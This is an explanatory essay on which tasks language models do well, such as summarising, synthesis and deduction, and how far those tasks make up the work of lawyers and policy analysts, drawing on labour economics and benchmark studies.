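# Which cognitive tasks language models do well, and how far those tasks make up professional work

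## Language models, tasks and white-collar occupations

A language model is a computer program trained to predict text and then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Office workers use them to summarize reports, compare documents, draft letters and answer questions, and to an outsider, much white-collar work seems to consist of these tasks. Economists, employers and the companies that build the models disagree about how much of a professional's job a model can do, and whether that is the part that matters.

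A lawyer advising a furniture importer on whether to settle a dispute over a late shipment reads the contract, two years of emails and about thirty earlier court decisions. The lawyer picks out the relevant facts and rulings, works out where the courts have disagreed, and writes four pages that end in a recommendation. A policy analyst in a housing ministry does something similar with several hundred responses to a public consultation and a set of studies, and writes a paper on what people think and what the ministry should do. Given the same material and the same request, a language model produces a document with the same structure within minutes. In *Will AI Make Lawyers Richer or Put Them Out of Work?*, the columnist Fox (2025) writes that what these models do "is similar to what many lawyers do".

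People draw a weak and a strong conclusion from this. The weak one is that language models do many of the tasks in professional jobs well, which researchers can test by giving models and professionals the same work and comparing the results. The strong one is that those tasks are the core of the jobs, so that a model can already do the central part of what a lawyer or an analyst does. Tests of models cannot establish this by themselves, because it is also a claim about the jobs. Somebody who accepts that the model's memo is good may still think that the importer is paying for something else, such as a judgement about which risk to run, or a person who will answer for the advice if it turns out badly.

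Public statements often blur the difference between automating tasks and automating jobs. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, predicted "human-level performance on most, if not all professional tasks" (Angelo 2026, *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*). The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* gives fuller wording, in which he names lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people and says that AI will fully automate most of their tasks within 12 to 18 months. The forecast covers only the number of tasks. Which tasks are central to a job wouldn't matter if AI could do all of them, but if it can do only most, the rest could be trivial paperwork or the reason the job exists.

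MIT Sloan Management Review's *Will Large Language Models Really Change How Work Is Done?* took roughly the opposite view. It said that most uses of the models involve manipulating existing information. In a survey it cites, summarising and report-writing made up 35% of uses, and extracting information from documents 33%. But it argued that there was not yet evidence that the models could do all the tasks in any given job. Its sources are old, running only to 2023, but it is still common to accept something like the weak form and deny that it settles anything about whole jobs.

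### What a language model is

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Askitas (2025), in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, compares this with an autoregressive model, which forecasts a series of numbers, such as a share price, from its own past values. The preceding tokens correspond to the past prices.

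Training has two stages. In the first, called pre-training, the program goes through an enormous quantity of books, web pages and computer code, predicting the next token at each point. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Predicting the next clause of a contract well depends on how contracts usually run, which terms go together and what tends to follow a definition, and the parameters come to encode much of this without anyone telling the program what a contract is. After pre-training, the model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions, since the text after a question on a web page may well be another question.

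The second stage, post-training, makes the model useful. In one part of it, people write good answers for the model to imitate, or compare two of its answers and mark the better one, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. In another part, the model practices on problems with answers that a program can check, such as a mathematics exercise with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens the patterns that led to correct ones. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific review of the field, improvements in ability increasingly come from this stage.

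Askitas gives a common description of language models, calling them "highly scalable statistical mirrors" that are good at imitation and recombination. Askitas concludes that they suit work where a high-quality prediction is enough, such as refining an idea, drafting an introductory paragraph or summarising a document. The description is fair for a model that has only been pre-trained, but it fits less well once the model has also been trained on a great many problems that reward only correct answers, however unusual the method.

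An agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as a search engine, a folder of files or a program that runs code. The model issues a command, software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces its next step. This repeats until the work is done. In the importer's case, somebody has to give a model without tools the thirty court decisions. An agent can search a case database, open the decisions, find that a higher court overturned one of them, look for the later ruling and save a draft in the firm's usual format. Much professional work consists of finding the material, so agents widen the range of tasks to which the weak form could apply.

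### Jobs as sets of tasks

Both forms of the claim require some way of dividing a job into parts. Economists use the task, which Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, define as "a unit of work activity that produces output". They distinguish it from a skill, which is a capability that a worker can apply to various tasks. Drafting a memo and checking an invoice are tasks, while knowing contract law is a skill. An occupation is a kind of job with a characteristic set of tasks. Knowing an occupation's tasks is not enough to predict what will happen to it when a machine takes over some of them. Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but the two occupations fared in opposite ways, as Autor and Thompson (2026) point out in *Beyond Job Displacement*.

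Both the lawyer and the analyst summarise and synthesise. Summarising means shortening material while keeping its main content, as when the lawyer reduces a sixty-page contract to half a page. Synthesis means combining several sources or opinions into one account that none of them states alone, for example that courts generally enforce clauses of this type but make an exception when the seller gave early warning. Checking each sentence against its source will not catch every error in a synthesis. DeYoung (2023), *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, gives the example of film reviews, where a synopsis should reflect the critics' average view, and the more serious example of medical reviews that combine clinical trials with conflicting results. Suppose two trials out of ten found a benefit. A text that describes those two at length and mentions the others in passing may mislead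 the doctor who reads it, even if it contains no false statement. The recommendation at the end of the lawyer's memo goes beyond synthesis, because it depends on what the client wants and can afford to lose.

The standard inventory of tasks in the United States is O*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations, which covers 923 occupations in detail. Its *Task Statements* file held 18,838 entries after the August 2026 release, or about twenty per occupation. Each entry belongs to only one occupation, so two jobs that both involve writing reports have separate entries for it. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), people who do the job and occupational experts rate how relevant, important and frequent each task is, and the database also includes ratings of the abilities, knowledge, training and working conditions that go with the job.

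The entry for lawyers illustrates how finely the work is divided into tasks. VAView's *Lawyers*, a careers page that reproduces an earlier release, lists 22 tasks. Some are close to the example above, such as interpreting laws and rulings, analysing the probable outcome of a case from precedents, searching legal records in order to write opinions, and preparing and reviewing contracts. Others require interacting with people, such as interviewing witnesses, negotiating a settlement or representing a client in court. A single task can also combine several kinds of work. For example, "Evaluate findings and develop strategies and arguments" includes reading that resembles summarising and a choice of strategy that does not.

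O*NET labels a task "Core" if at least 67% of respondents call it relevant to their work and its average importance is at least 3.0 on a five-point scale, and "Supplemental" otherwise. These labels don't settle which tasks are at the core of a job. For lawyers, supervising legal assistants and doing the firm's administration are Core tasks, while presenting cases to juries and writing appeal briefs are Supplemental. This is probably because many lawyers never take part in a trial, and a task that only a minority performs fails the relevance test however much skill it takes or however well it pays. The labels also vary between lists. An undated list from Irvine Valley College, a community college in California, apparently drawn from another O*NET release, puts jury selection and appeal briefs among the core tasks.

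The label fits policy analysts even less well. O*NET has no separate entry for them, and Singulariki's *Political Scientists*, a third-party copy of the data, lists "Policy Analyst" as an alternative title for political scientists. O*NET's *Political Scientists* rates the importance of tasks from 0 to 100. Teaching political science ranks highest, at 90. Advising government officials scores 43, and drafting legislative proposals and policy papers scores 30, the lowest on the list. O*NET classes both as Supplemental tasks. Most survey respondents presumably worked at universities. For an analyst in a ministry, the order of importance is nearly reversed.

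The strong form therefore needs its own definition of a core task. In this sense, a core task is one that clients or employers pay members of an occupation to do skillfully, as opposed to one that supports that work. No database directly records which tasks these are. O*NET lists the candidates, but someone still has to argue which of them clients or employers are paying for.

### Routine and non-routine work

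Long before language models, *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) set out a theory of which tasks machines would take over, and it shaped two decades of research on computers and jobs. It defines a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules that a programmer has written down, regardless of how dull or frequent the task is. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque are everyday tasks for most adults, yet both counted as non-routine because nobody could state the rules for doing them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made the underlying point in 1966, when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell."

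Autor and colleagues combined this distinction with a second one, between manual tasks and tasks that involve thinking or dealing with people, and predicted how computers would affect each combination.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and dealing with people | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace much of the labour. | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing. Computers make the worker more productive. |
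| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace much of the labour. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers have little effect either way. |

The reasoning behind the top row fits in one equation. Let total output be

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1,

where L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital and L_N is non-routine labour. Routine labour and computers appear as a sum, so a unit of one replaces a unit of the other, and the wage for routine work cannot stay above the price of a computer that does the same work. As computers get cheaper, that wage falls and firms use more routine input in total. Non-routine labour sits outside the bracket, and it gains. The output from one more unit of it is β × ((L_R + C) / L_N)^(1−β), which grows with the bracket. If β is one half, a fourfold increase in routine input doubles the value of an extra hour of non-routine work.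 In plain terms, cheap and thorough searches of the case law make the lawyer who interprets the cases worth more.

The theory fit the data of its time well. In American records covering 1960 to 1998, work began shifting from routine to non-routine tasks in the 1970s, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that adopted computers fastest. Autor and colleagues estimated that such changes could explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

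Autor and colleagues' whole argument assumes that a computer needs somebody to write down the rules it follows. They knew this might change. They wrote that tasks demanding flexibility and complex communication "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization", and in a footnote they described neural networks, the family of programs to which language models belong, as software still under development that had so far played little part.

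Earlier theory assumed that a computer needs explicit rules to do a task, but language models can learn from examples instead. Nobody has written down the rules for a persuasive legal argument, but lawyers have written a vast number of arguments that a model can learn from. *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024) argues that AI reverses the strengths and weaknesses of older computing, which followed explicit procedures almost without fault but could not acquire tacit knowledge, the kind people have but cannot spell out. Autor gives writing a legal brief as an example of work that calls for judgement beyond the rules. Autor's related claim that AI cannot be trusted with facts and numbers has become less accurate, because training on problems with checkable answers directly addresses that weakness and models with tools can use ordinary software for arithmetic.

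Autor argues that AI could let nurses, paralegals and others with some training take on decisions now reserved for doctors and lawyers. He calls this a claim about what is attainable, not a forecast, and does not conclude that experts will become superfluous. But professionals can no longer take reassurance from the 2003 equation, in which their labour gained because computers (C) could replace routine labour (L_R) but not non-routine labour (L_N). A program that produces passable legal writing is at least a partial substitute for non-routine labour, while it also does the searching and sorting that made such labour more valuable. The equation does not show which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between non-routine tasks. Legal writing, for example, produces text that a program can learn from, while managing people mostly does not. The distinction between routine and non-routine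 work therefore no longer shows which professional tasks machines can do, and economists now give each of O*NET's statements an exposure score, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

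## Why training on text favours typical answers

A typical answer to a question is the one most common in the relevant training text. Training a model to predict text biases its output towards such answers, and the software that turns its predictions into text usually strengthens the bias. In *Mean Articulation Machines*, an article in the management journal *Strategy Science*, McBride (2026) traces both the strengths and the failures of language models to this bias. One of the article's examples is the authorship of *Hamlet*. Suppose that 90% of the relevant text credits Shakespeare and 10% credits Christopher Marlowe, and that somebody asks a model who wrote the play.

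### From frequencies to answers

In pre-training, the model assigns some probability q to "Shakespeare" as the next word and, leaving out all other names, 1 − q to "Marlowe". The penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. The average penalty over the whole text is

0.9 × (−ln q) + 0.1 × (−ln(1 − q)),

which is smallest when q is exactly 0.9. A well-trained model therefore gives each name roughly the share it has in the text. Nothing has exaggerated the majority view yet, and a model that answered at these odds would name Marlowe one time in ten.

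The exaggeration comes from sampling, the step in which software picks a token from the probabilities. Most systems have a setting called temperature, written T. If z_i is the model's raw score for token i, the software picks that token with probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens. A temperature of 1 gives the learned probabilities. Any other temperature has the same effect as raising each learned probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, and the probability of "Shakespeare" is 0.81/0.82, or 98.8%.

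A memo involves many such choices of arguments, examples and phrasing, so the effect compounds. The last column below shows the result, assuming ten independent choices, each with a 90/10 split.

| Temperature | Chance of the 90% answer | Chance that all ten choices go the common way |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 1 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 88% |
| Close to 0 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

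At temperature 1, about two memos in three would contain at least one unusual choice. At 0.5, only about one in nine would.

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens. Under top-p sampling, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total and drops the rest. If the total is 0.9, "Shakespeare" reaches it alone and "Marlowe" can never appear. McBride writes that a model with default settings will almost always answer "Shakespeare". That is right for low temperatures and for cut-offs like this one, but the answer depends on the operator's sampling settings as well as on the training.

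The text a model draws on also depends on the question. Somebody who asks for the best case that Marlowe wrote *Hamlet* gets the typical argument of Marlowe's supporters, and somebody who uses a lawyer's vocabulary gets an answer based on what lawyers write. The typical answer may be false. McBride gives the example of the belief that frightened ostriches bury their heads in the sand, which is common in text because people enjoy repeating it. Post-training with human judges makes such errors rarer but does not eliminate them.

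### Ciphers and counting

Frequency in text is some guide to the truth on a question of fact, but it should not matter for a mechanical task, so mechanical tasks are a good test of how strongly models favour typical answers. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested models on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12, though the two are equally easy to decode by hand. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

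When a language model decodes a message wrongly, the result can still be good English. The answer has to match the code, but training on text also favours probable sentences, and that preference has more influence when the model applies the decoding rule unreliably. McCoy and colleagues measured this by varying how probable the correct answer was while keeping the rule the same. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was improbable. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

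Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, treated a model's log-odds for an answer as the sum of a fixed preference for that answer and the evidence in the prompt. To isolate the preference, they asked three small models which alphabet shift had produced a string of random letters. A random string contains no evidence for any shift, so any pattern in the answers reflects the fixed preference. All three models strongly favoured certain shifts. The approach also explains why good models avoid this bias on easy questions, where strong evidence outweighs the preference.

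Later models do much better than GPT-4. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. But it still did better when the correct answer was more probable. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, and it used more tokens on the improbable ones.

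By 2025, the strongest reasoning models had almost stopped having trouble with rare shifts. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested every shift from 1 to 25 on seven-letter words. With only a brief instruction, Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44% of them, GPT-4o 80%, and OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, 98%. McBride cites the 2023 cipher failures as evidence that models basically cannot apply a deductive rule, but o3-mini is a clear counterexample. The test words all came from the most probable group, though, so the results don't show whether models still struggle with improbable answers.

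The evidence from counting is more mixed. In 2023 GPT-4 answered "30" when asked to count the letters in a string of 30 and in a string of 29, and 30 appears much more often in text than 29. In the letter-counting test in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six newer models scored 80.3% overall without reasoning and 99.3% with it. GPT-5.4 got one item wrong in all 100 attempts without reasoning and right in all 100 with it.

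In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested 205 models on a harder version, counting a long row of identical symbols. Every model whose limit they could determine lost count at some length. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Turning reasoning on produced no median gain across 77 models that allow both settings. Making a note partway through does not help, because the symbol where the model stopped looks the same as the others. Many of the large errors landed on round numbers, much as GPT-4's had. A model that can run code avoids the problem by counting the symbols in one line.

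### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

Typical answers can still be good. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, explains why a program that has only learned to predict what people would say can outperform them. The simplest reason is that individual judgements contain random errors, which tend to cancel out when averaged.

Suppose the furniture importer's claim is worth $100,000 and 25 lawyers estimate its value. Each estimate is right on average but has a standard error of $20,000. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the average estimate is $20,000 divided by the square root of 25, or $4,000. A model that has learned to give the average answer is therefore five times as accurate as a typical lawyer in the group, without having any information that the lawyers lack.

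Independence matters a great deal here. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the lawyers' errors have a correlation of only 0.25, the standard error of the average of 25 estimates is about $10,600, and adding more lawyers can't bring it below $10,000. Averaging doesn't reduce a mistake they all share at all, such as not having heard of a recent ruling.

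For a choice between options, the equivalent of the average is a majority vote, and sampling at low temperature gives nearly the same result. Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* describes a model that has learned to predict the moves of mediocre chess players. If 40% of them would find the best move in a position and the rest would scatter over many worse ones, the model at low temperature plays the best move nearly every time. If 60% would fall into the same trap, the model nearly always falls into it too.

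Training on text also helps because people mostly write about what they know. Hydrologists write a disproportionate share of the text about water, so the typical answer to a question about water is close to a hydrologist's answer, and the same model answers questions about insects like an entomologist. *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (Cunningham, 2025) builds on this idea and describes chatbots as a way of sharing knowledge that is already public. Much of a junior lawyer's research, for example, consists of questions that somebody has already answered in print. The typical answer is less reliable when the people who write the most are the least accurate, as Cunningham notes of conspiracy theories.

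A model can also combine what different people know. In Cunningham's formal version, the answer to a question is a sum of contributions from the question's features. Suppose two lawyers have both seen cases like the importer's settle for $100,000 when the seller gave no warning and the contract had a penalty clause. One has also seen cases settle for $80,000 when the seller did give warning, and the other has seen cases settle for $70,000 when there was no penalty clause. Neither can estimate the settlement for a case with a warning and no clause. A model trained on both lawyers' records can subtract $20,000 for the warning and $30,000 for the missing clause, which gives $50,000. That figure appears nowhere in the text, and it is right only if the two effects add up.

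According to Cunningham, a model can beat the average person just by cancelling noise, and can beat the best single person across all questions by combining expertise. Beating whoever is best on each question is much harder, and averaging cannot do it. Cunningham suggests this would take something like combining knowledge as described above, better starting assumptions than people have, or access to tacit knowledge. For example, people can often recognise a persuasive paragraph they couldn't have written, and a model trained on their ratings can use that ability to produce one.

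### McBride's range of tasks

If a language model's output tends towards what is typical of existing text, a task should be easier for the model the more its solution resembles what people have already written. *Mean Articulation Machines* uses this principle to rank the work of business strategists.

| Difficulty for models, according to McBride | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Easy | Search, restating an idea, aggregating documents, giving the consensus view, filling in document templates, imitating a style, applying a standard framework |
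| Somewhat harder | Analogy, recombining familiar ideas, simple strategy suggestions, consensus questions with some dissent, generalising from examples, routine mathematics |
| Hard | Finding the best explanation for a puzzling fact, strict deduction, tracing cause and effect, new ideas that contradict little |
| Hardest | Decisions under deep uncertainty, long-range planning, new ideas that contradict several established beliefs |

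Most of what the lawyer and the policy analyst do before making a recommendation belongs in the top row, and McBride thinks the models can do most tasks competently.

The bottom row is based on two historical cases. In 2006 the industry consensus was that a good phone had a physical keyboard, a removable battery and a plastic screen, and Apple's iPhone went against all three. Einstein's special relativity discarded both absolute time and the ether. McBride argues that a model trained on the text of 1905 or 2006 would have repeated the consensus, and that language models with their current architecture "will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs". McBride adds that telling the model to reject the accepted view would not solve the problem, because the user would have to know which view to reject and what to put in its place.

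The ordering is plausible for a model that has only been through pre-training, but the benchmark figures behind it are weak. McBride puts models about 30% below people on formal tests of deduction, then about 20% below in the next sentence. The list of leading 2025 models includes "GPT-4.2" and "Gemini 2.0 Ultra", but OpenAI and Google released no models with those names. On a test of writing explanations for observations, McBride gives 72% for models in 2025 and 96% for people. Even if the 72% figure is right, models scored 45% in 2020, so this looks more like a closing gap than an architectural limit.

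### Training on problems with checkable answers

In replying about which accepted view to reject, McBride overlooks the option of trying many candidates and checking the results. Nobody needs to know in advance which unusual idea is right if there is an easy and reliable way to recognise it afterwards. Post-training on problems with checkable answers works this way.

Suppose that a common method for solving a problem appears in 99% of the relevant text and fails, while a rare method appears in 1% and works. A model that imitates the text perfectly uses the rare method 1% of the time. Now suppose that the model attempts the problem many times, its answers are checked, and each round of training doubles the odds of the method that passes. The odds of the rare method start at 1 to 99. After ten rounds they are 1,024 to 99, and the model uses it 91% of the time. Frequency in the text determined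 only the starting odds, but these still matter because training cannot strengthen a method that the model never tries. A method with a one-in-a-million chance will very likely come up if the developer can run several million attempts.

Small experiments support the contrast. In *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026), researchers trained models on mathematics problems that lacked a necessary fact, so the right response was to notice the gap before solving anything. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, succeeded on 62.7% of problems after learning to imitate good responses and on 73.5% after learning by trial from the same data. Imitation also needs carefully worked solutions, which are hard to obtain for difficult problems (*Beyond Imitation*, 2026).

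The most important evidence comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, and a computer has checked the proof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. McBride's claim that breakthroughs are out of reach is therefore wrong, at least for mathematics. Work by thousands of agents over several days also weakens the case for putting long-range planning in the hardest group.

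In fairness to McBride, it is unclear where the idea for the Navier–Stokes proof came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. Solving an open problem by the accepted rules of mathematics is also different from discarding the rules, as Einstein did. McBride's narrower claim, that models will not produce true ideas that contradict several established beliefs at once, could still hold.

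Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, raises a more general objection to crediting models with reasoning, arguing that because training reproduces regularities in data, nothing guarantees that the output is logically consistent. The premise is true, but it implies little about what models can achieve. For example, when a computer checks a proof, the checker guarantees that the proof is valid, so the program that proposed it can be unreliable as long as it is right often enough to be worth running.

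### Work that is slow or impossible to check

Few professional questions have answers that a program can check. If the importer settles, nobody learns what the court would have decided. The ministry may find out in five years whether its housing policy worked, but not what would have happened under a different one. Developers therefore cannot train a model on millions of attempts scored against such outcomes. They can train it to imitate examples of good advice, or train it on people's ratings of advice. Cunningham's point about tacit knowledge implies that training on ratings can make a model's advice better than what the raters could write themselves. But the model learns to give advice that looks good to the raters, and a sound but unfamiliar recommendation may not look good to them.

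Models therefore probably still tend strongly towards typical answers in this kind of work, and McBride's account fits it better than it fits mathematics. Often this does little harm. If the importer's dispute is ordinary, the typical advice of lawyers who write about such disputes is good advice. The risk is that the model will give the same advice, just as fluently, in an unusual case that resembles an ordinary one.

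Some of the skill that models gain on checkable problems may carry over to work such as reading contracts, where a lawyer has to follow what a clause actually says even when a more usual clause would say something else. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested something similar with heavily nested sentences that described either plausible or implausible events. On hard questions about sentences at one of the higher levels of nesting, reasoning first raised the score of Anthropic's Claude from 18.0% to 58.8% on plausible sentences and from 15.6% to 60.8% on implausible ones. Reasoning helped Claude follow the grammar when the meaning gave no help. However, Gemini and DeepSeek improved more on the plausible sentences, and a score of about 60% is still poor.

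Even when a piece of work can't be checked as a whole, parts of it can. A program can confirm that each case in the lawyer's memo exists, that the quotations are accurate and that the damages add up, and developers can train models on all of these checks. The memo's recommendation is harder to check. In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, which introduces the journal issue containing McBride's article, Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) expect AI to enter strategy work where its performance is easiest to measure, even if the deepest reasoning lies elsewhere. They add that adoption will depend on verification and governance as well as ability. If they are right, the order in which AI takes on professional tasks will depend partly on how easy each one is to grade.

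### Whether different models give the same answer

Companies train their models on much the same public text, so different models probably give similar typical answers. McBride cites Wenger and Kenett's 2025 work on creative writing, in which models converged on common themes. McBride worries that competing firms will all receive the same strategic advice. This is most plausible when there is a lot of text on a question and most of it agrees.

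The models differ more on arbitrary details. The small models that Cheng and colleagues tested each favoured different cipher shifts, although all had presumably seen the same popular shifts in their training text. Dai and Fan found that the length at which a model loses count, together with its wrong answers around that length, was distinctive enough to identify the model. Of the 47 errors that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash made past that length, 32 were exactly 100 too low.

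Asking several models therefore works as a check on slips of this kind, since another company's model is unlikely to make the same one. It works much less well against misconceptions that are widespread in the training text. In the formula for averages, the correlation ρ is low for the slips and high for the misconceptions. People who rely on the same model also make correlated errors. If the 25 lawyers who value the importer's claim all start from one model's estimate, averaging their opinions removes little of the error that the model introduced.

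## Summarising one document or many

Language models should be good at summarising, because the input contains all the material, the training text contains millions of summaries to imitate, and McBride puts aggregating documents in the easiest group of tasks. Some researchers concluded in 2023 that models had nearly solved the problem, but in a more careful comparison in 2026, readers still ranked summaries by people above those by much stronger models. The disagreement is partly about how to measure the quality of a summary.

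### What a good summary requires

Suppose the importer's lawyer wants a half-page summary of what the sixty-page contract says about late delivery. The writer has to select the relevant clauses, shorten them, keep their meaning, and put them in an order the lawyer can follow. Brevity conflicts with accuracy, because dropping the words "unless the seller gave fourteen days' notice" would make the summary false, but keeping every such condition would make it too long.

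For many years, the standard measure of summary quality was a single score, ROUGE, which counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote. A good summary that uses different words scores badly, and the score means little if the reference is poor.

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) measured each aim of summarising separately. Raters who could see the source scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness (whether it selected the right content), faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. Software calculated each summary's length relative to the source and how closely it followed the source's order.

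Faithfulness also allows a finer check, in which a language model splits the summary into single claims and looks for evidence for each. Take the sentence "The buyer may reject furniture that arrives more than 30 days late, which is normal in the trade." It contains three claims: that the buyer may reject late furniture, that the limit is 30 days, and that such a limit is normal. The score is

supported claims / all claims.

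The sentence scores 2/3 if the checker may use only the contract, which does not mention the rest of the trade, and 3/3 if the checker may also search the web and finds that the limit is normal. The choice of evidence therefore decides whether helpful background counts as an error. Neither version detects omissions, so a summary consisting of one true sentence scores 100%.

### People against models in 2026

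Liu and colleagues used five collections of documents that already had human summaries: Chinese web novels, research papers paired with news articles about them, groups of news stories on the same event, recorded scientific talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 all summarised the same documents between March and May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

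For each of 1,820 documents, three raters saw the source and six summaries in random order. They were not told that a person had written one of the six. They scored each summary on four five-point scales, then ranked all six. They ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human ones on coherence.

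A poor prompt does not explain the result. Liu and colleagues repeated the test on 120 documents with different instructions. The table shows how often raters preferred the human summary to the models' summaries on each scale.

| Instructions to the model | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence request | 75% | 74% | 50% | 53% |
| Detailed instructions, as in the main test | 71% | 68% | 42% | 49% |
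| The same, listing the main claims before writing | 66% | 65% | 42% | 54% |
| The same, then revising the draft against the source | 69% | 64% | 44% | 56% |

Detailed instructions and extra steps narrowed the human lead on content but did not remove it. Compared with the human summaries, those from all five models were longer relative to the source, followed its order more closely and used a narrower vocabulary. This style may explain the remaining gap, since a writer can go through a document from beginning to end without deciding what it is about.

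The models did worse relative to humans on longer papers. When Liu and colleagues divided the research papers into thirds by length, the human lead on informativeness grew from 0.18 points in the shortest third to 0.54 in the longest, and the models' small lead on coherence became a human lead. This matters for professional work because people mostly want summaries of documents that are too long to read.

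If models are better at form and people at content, combining them might work better than using either alone. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. In the experiment, 69 readers with a background in machine learning rated abstracts of research papers. They gave the highest ratings to abstracts written by a person and edited by a model, and the lowest to those a model wrote from the full paper. Most could not reliably tell which was which. The experiment used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so a stronger one would probably have done better on its own.

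### Why earlier studies found the opposite

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on summarising single news stories, several stories at once, dialogue and computer code, and on summarising English news in Chinese. Each of the five tests had 50 items and two raters, who compared summaries in pairs and chose the better one overall. The raters preferred the models' summaries to the human ones in every test. Other annotators then counted the sentences containing information that was wrong or absent from the source, and found 43 in GPT-4's summaries and 151 in the human ones. Pu and colleagues concluded that most conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary.

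Liu and colleagues blame the use of a single overall judgement, which lets a smooth style hide thin content. This can only be part of the explanation, because their own main result is also an overall ranking, and it favoured human writers even more than the separate scales did. Scoring four qualities first may have made the raters look harder for missing content, but nobody has tested this by having similar raters judge the same summaries with and without that step.

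The quality of the human summaries probably matters more. For news, Pu and colleagues followed the method of older datasets, which use the highlights that news sites print beside their articles. They made the Chinese summaries by running the English ones through Google Translate and having a graduate student correct the output. According to *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025), the reference summaries in such datasets averaged 3.6 out of 5 in an earlier test, and the models' summaries averaged 4.5.

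Weak references do not explain everything, since the same paper cites a study in which readers preferred models to freelance writers up to 84% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore had 81 crowd workers write new summaries, allowing up to two hours per document and banning AI tools. In all five collections, these summaries beat the models on content by slightly more than the original human summaries had. For the EU laws, the lead on informativeness rose from 0.45 to 0.51 points.

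The studies also differed in what they counted as an error. On average, 62% of the human errors that Pu's annotators marked were information that was not in the source, and some of it may have been true background. Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters by checking claims against the source alone. On news articles about research, where journalists often add context, the human texts scored 69% and the models averaged 74%, but people scored higher than the models when evidence from the web was allowed. In the other four collections, people led by about six points even when only the source counted, so treating added information as an error puts people at a disadvantage mainly in writing that is supposed to add background. Even the official summaries of EU laws scored only 85%, presumably because the automatic checker missed some of the evidence, so these scores are better for comparing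 writers than for estimating error rates.

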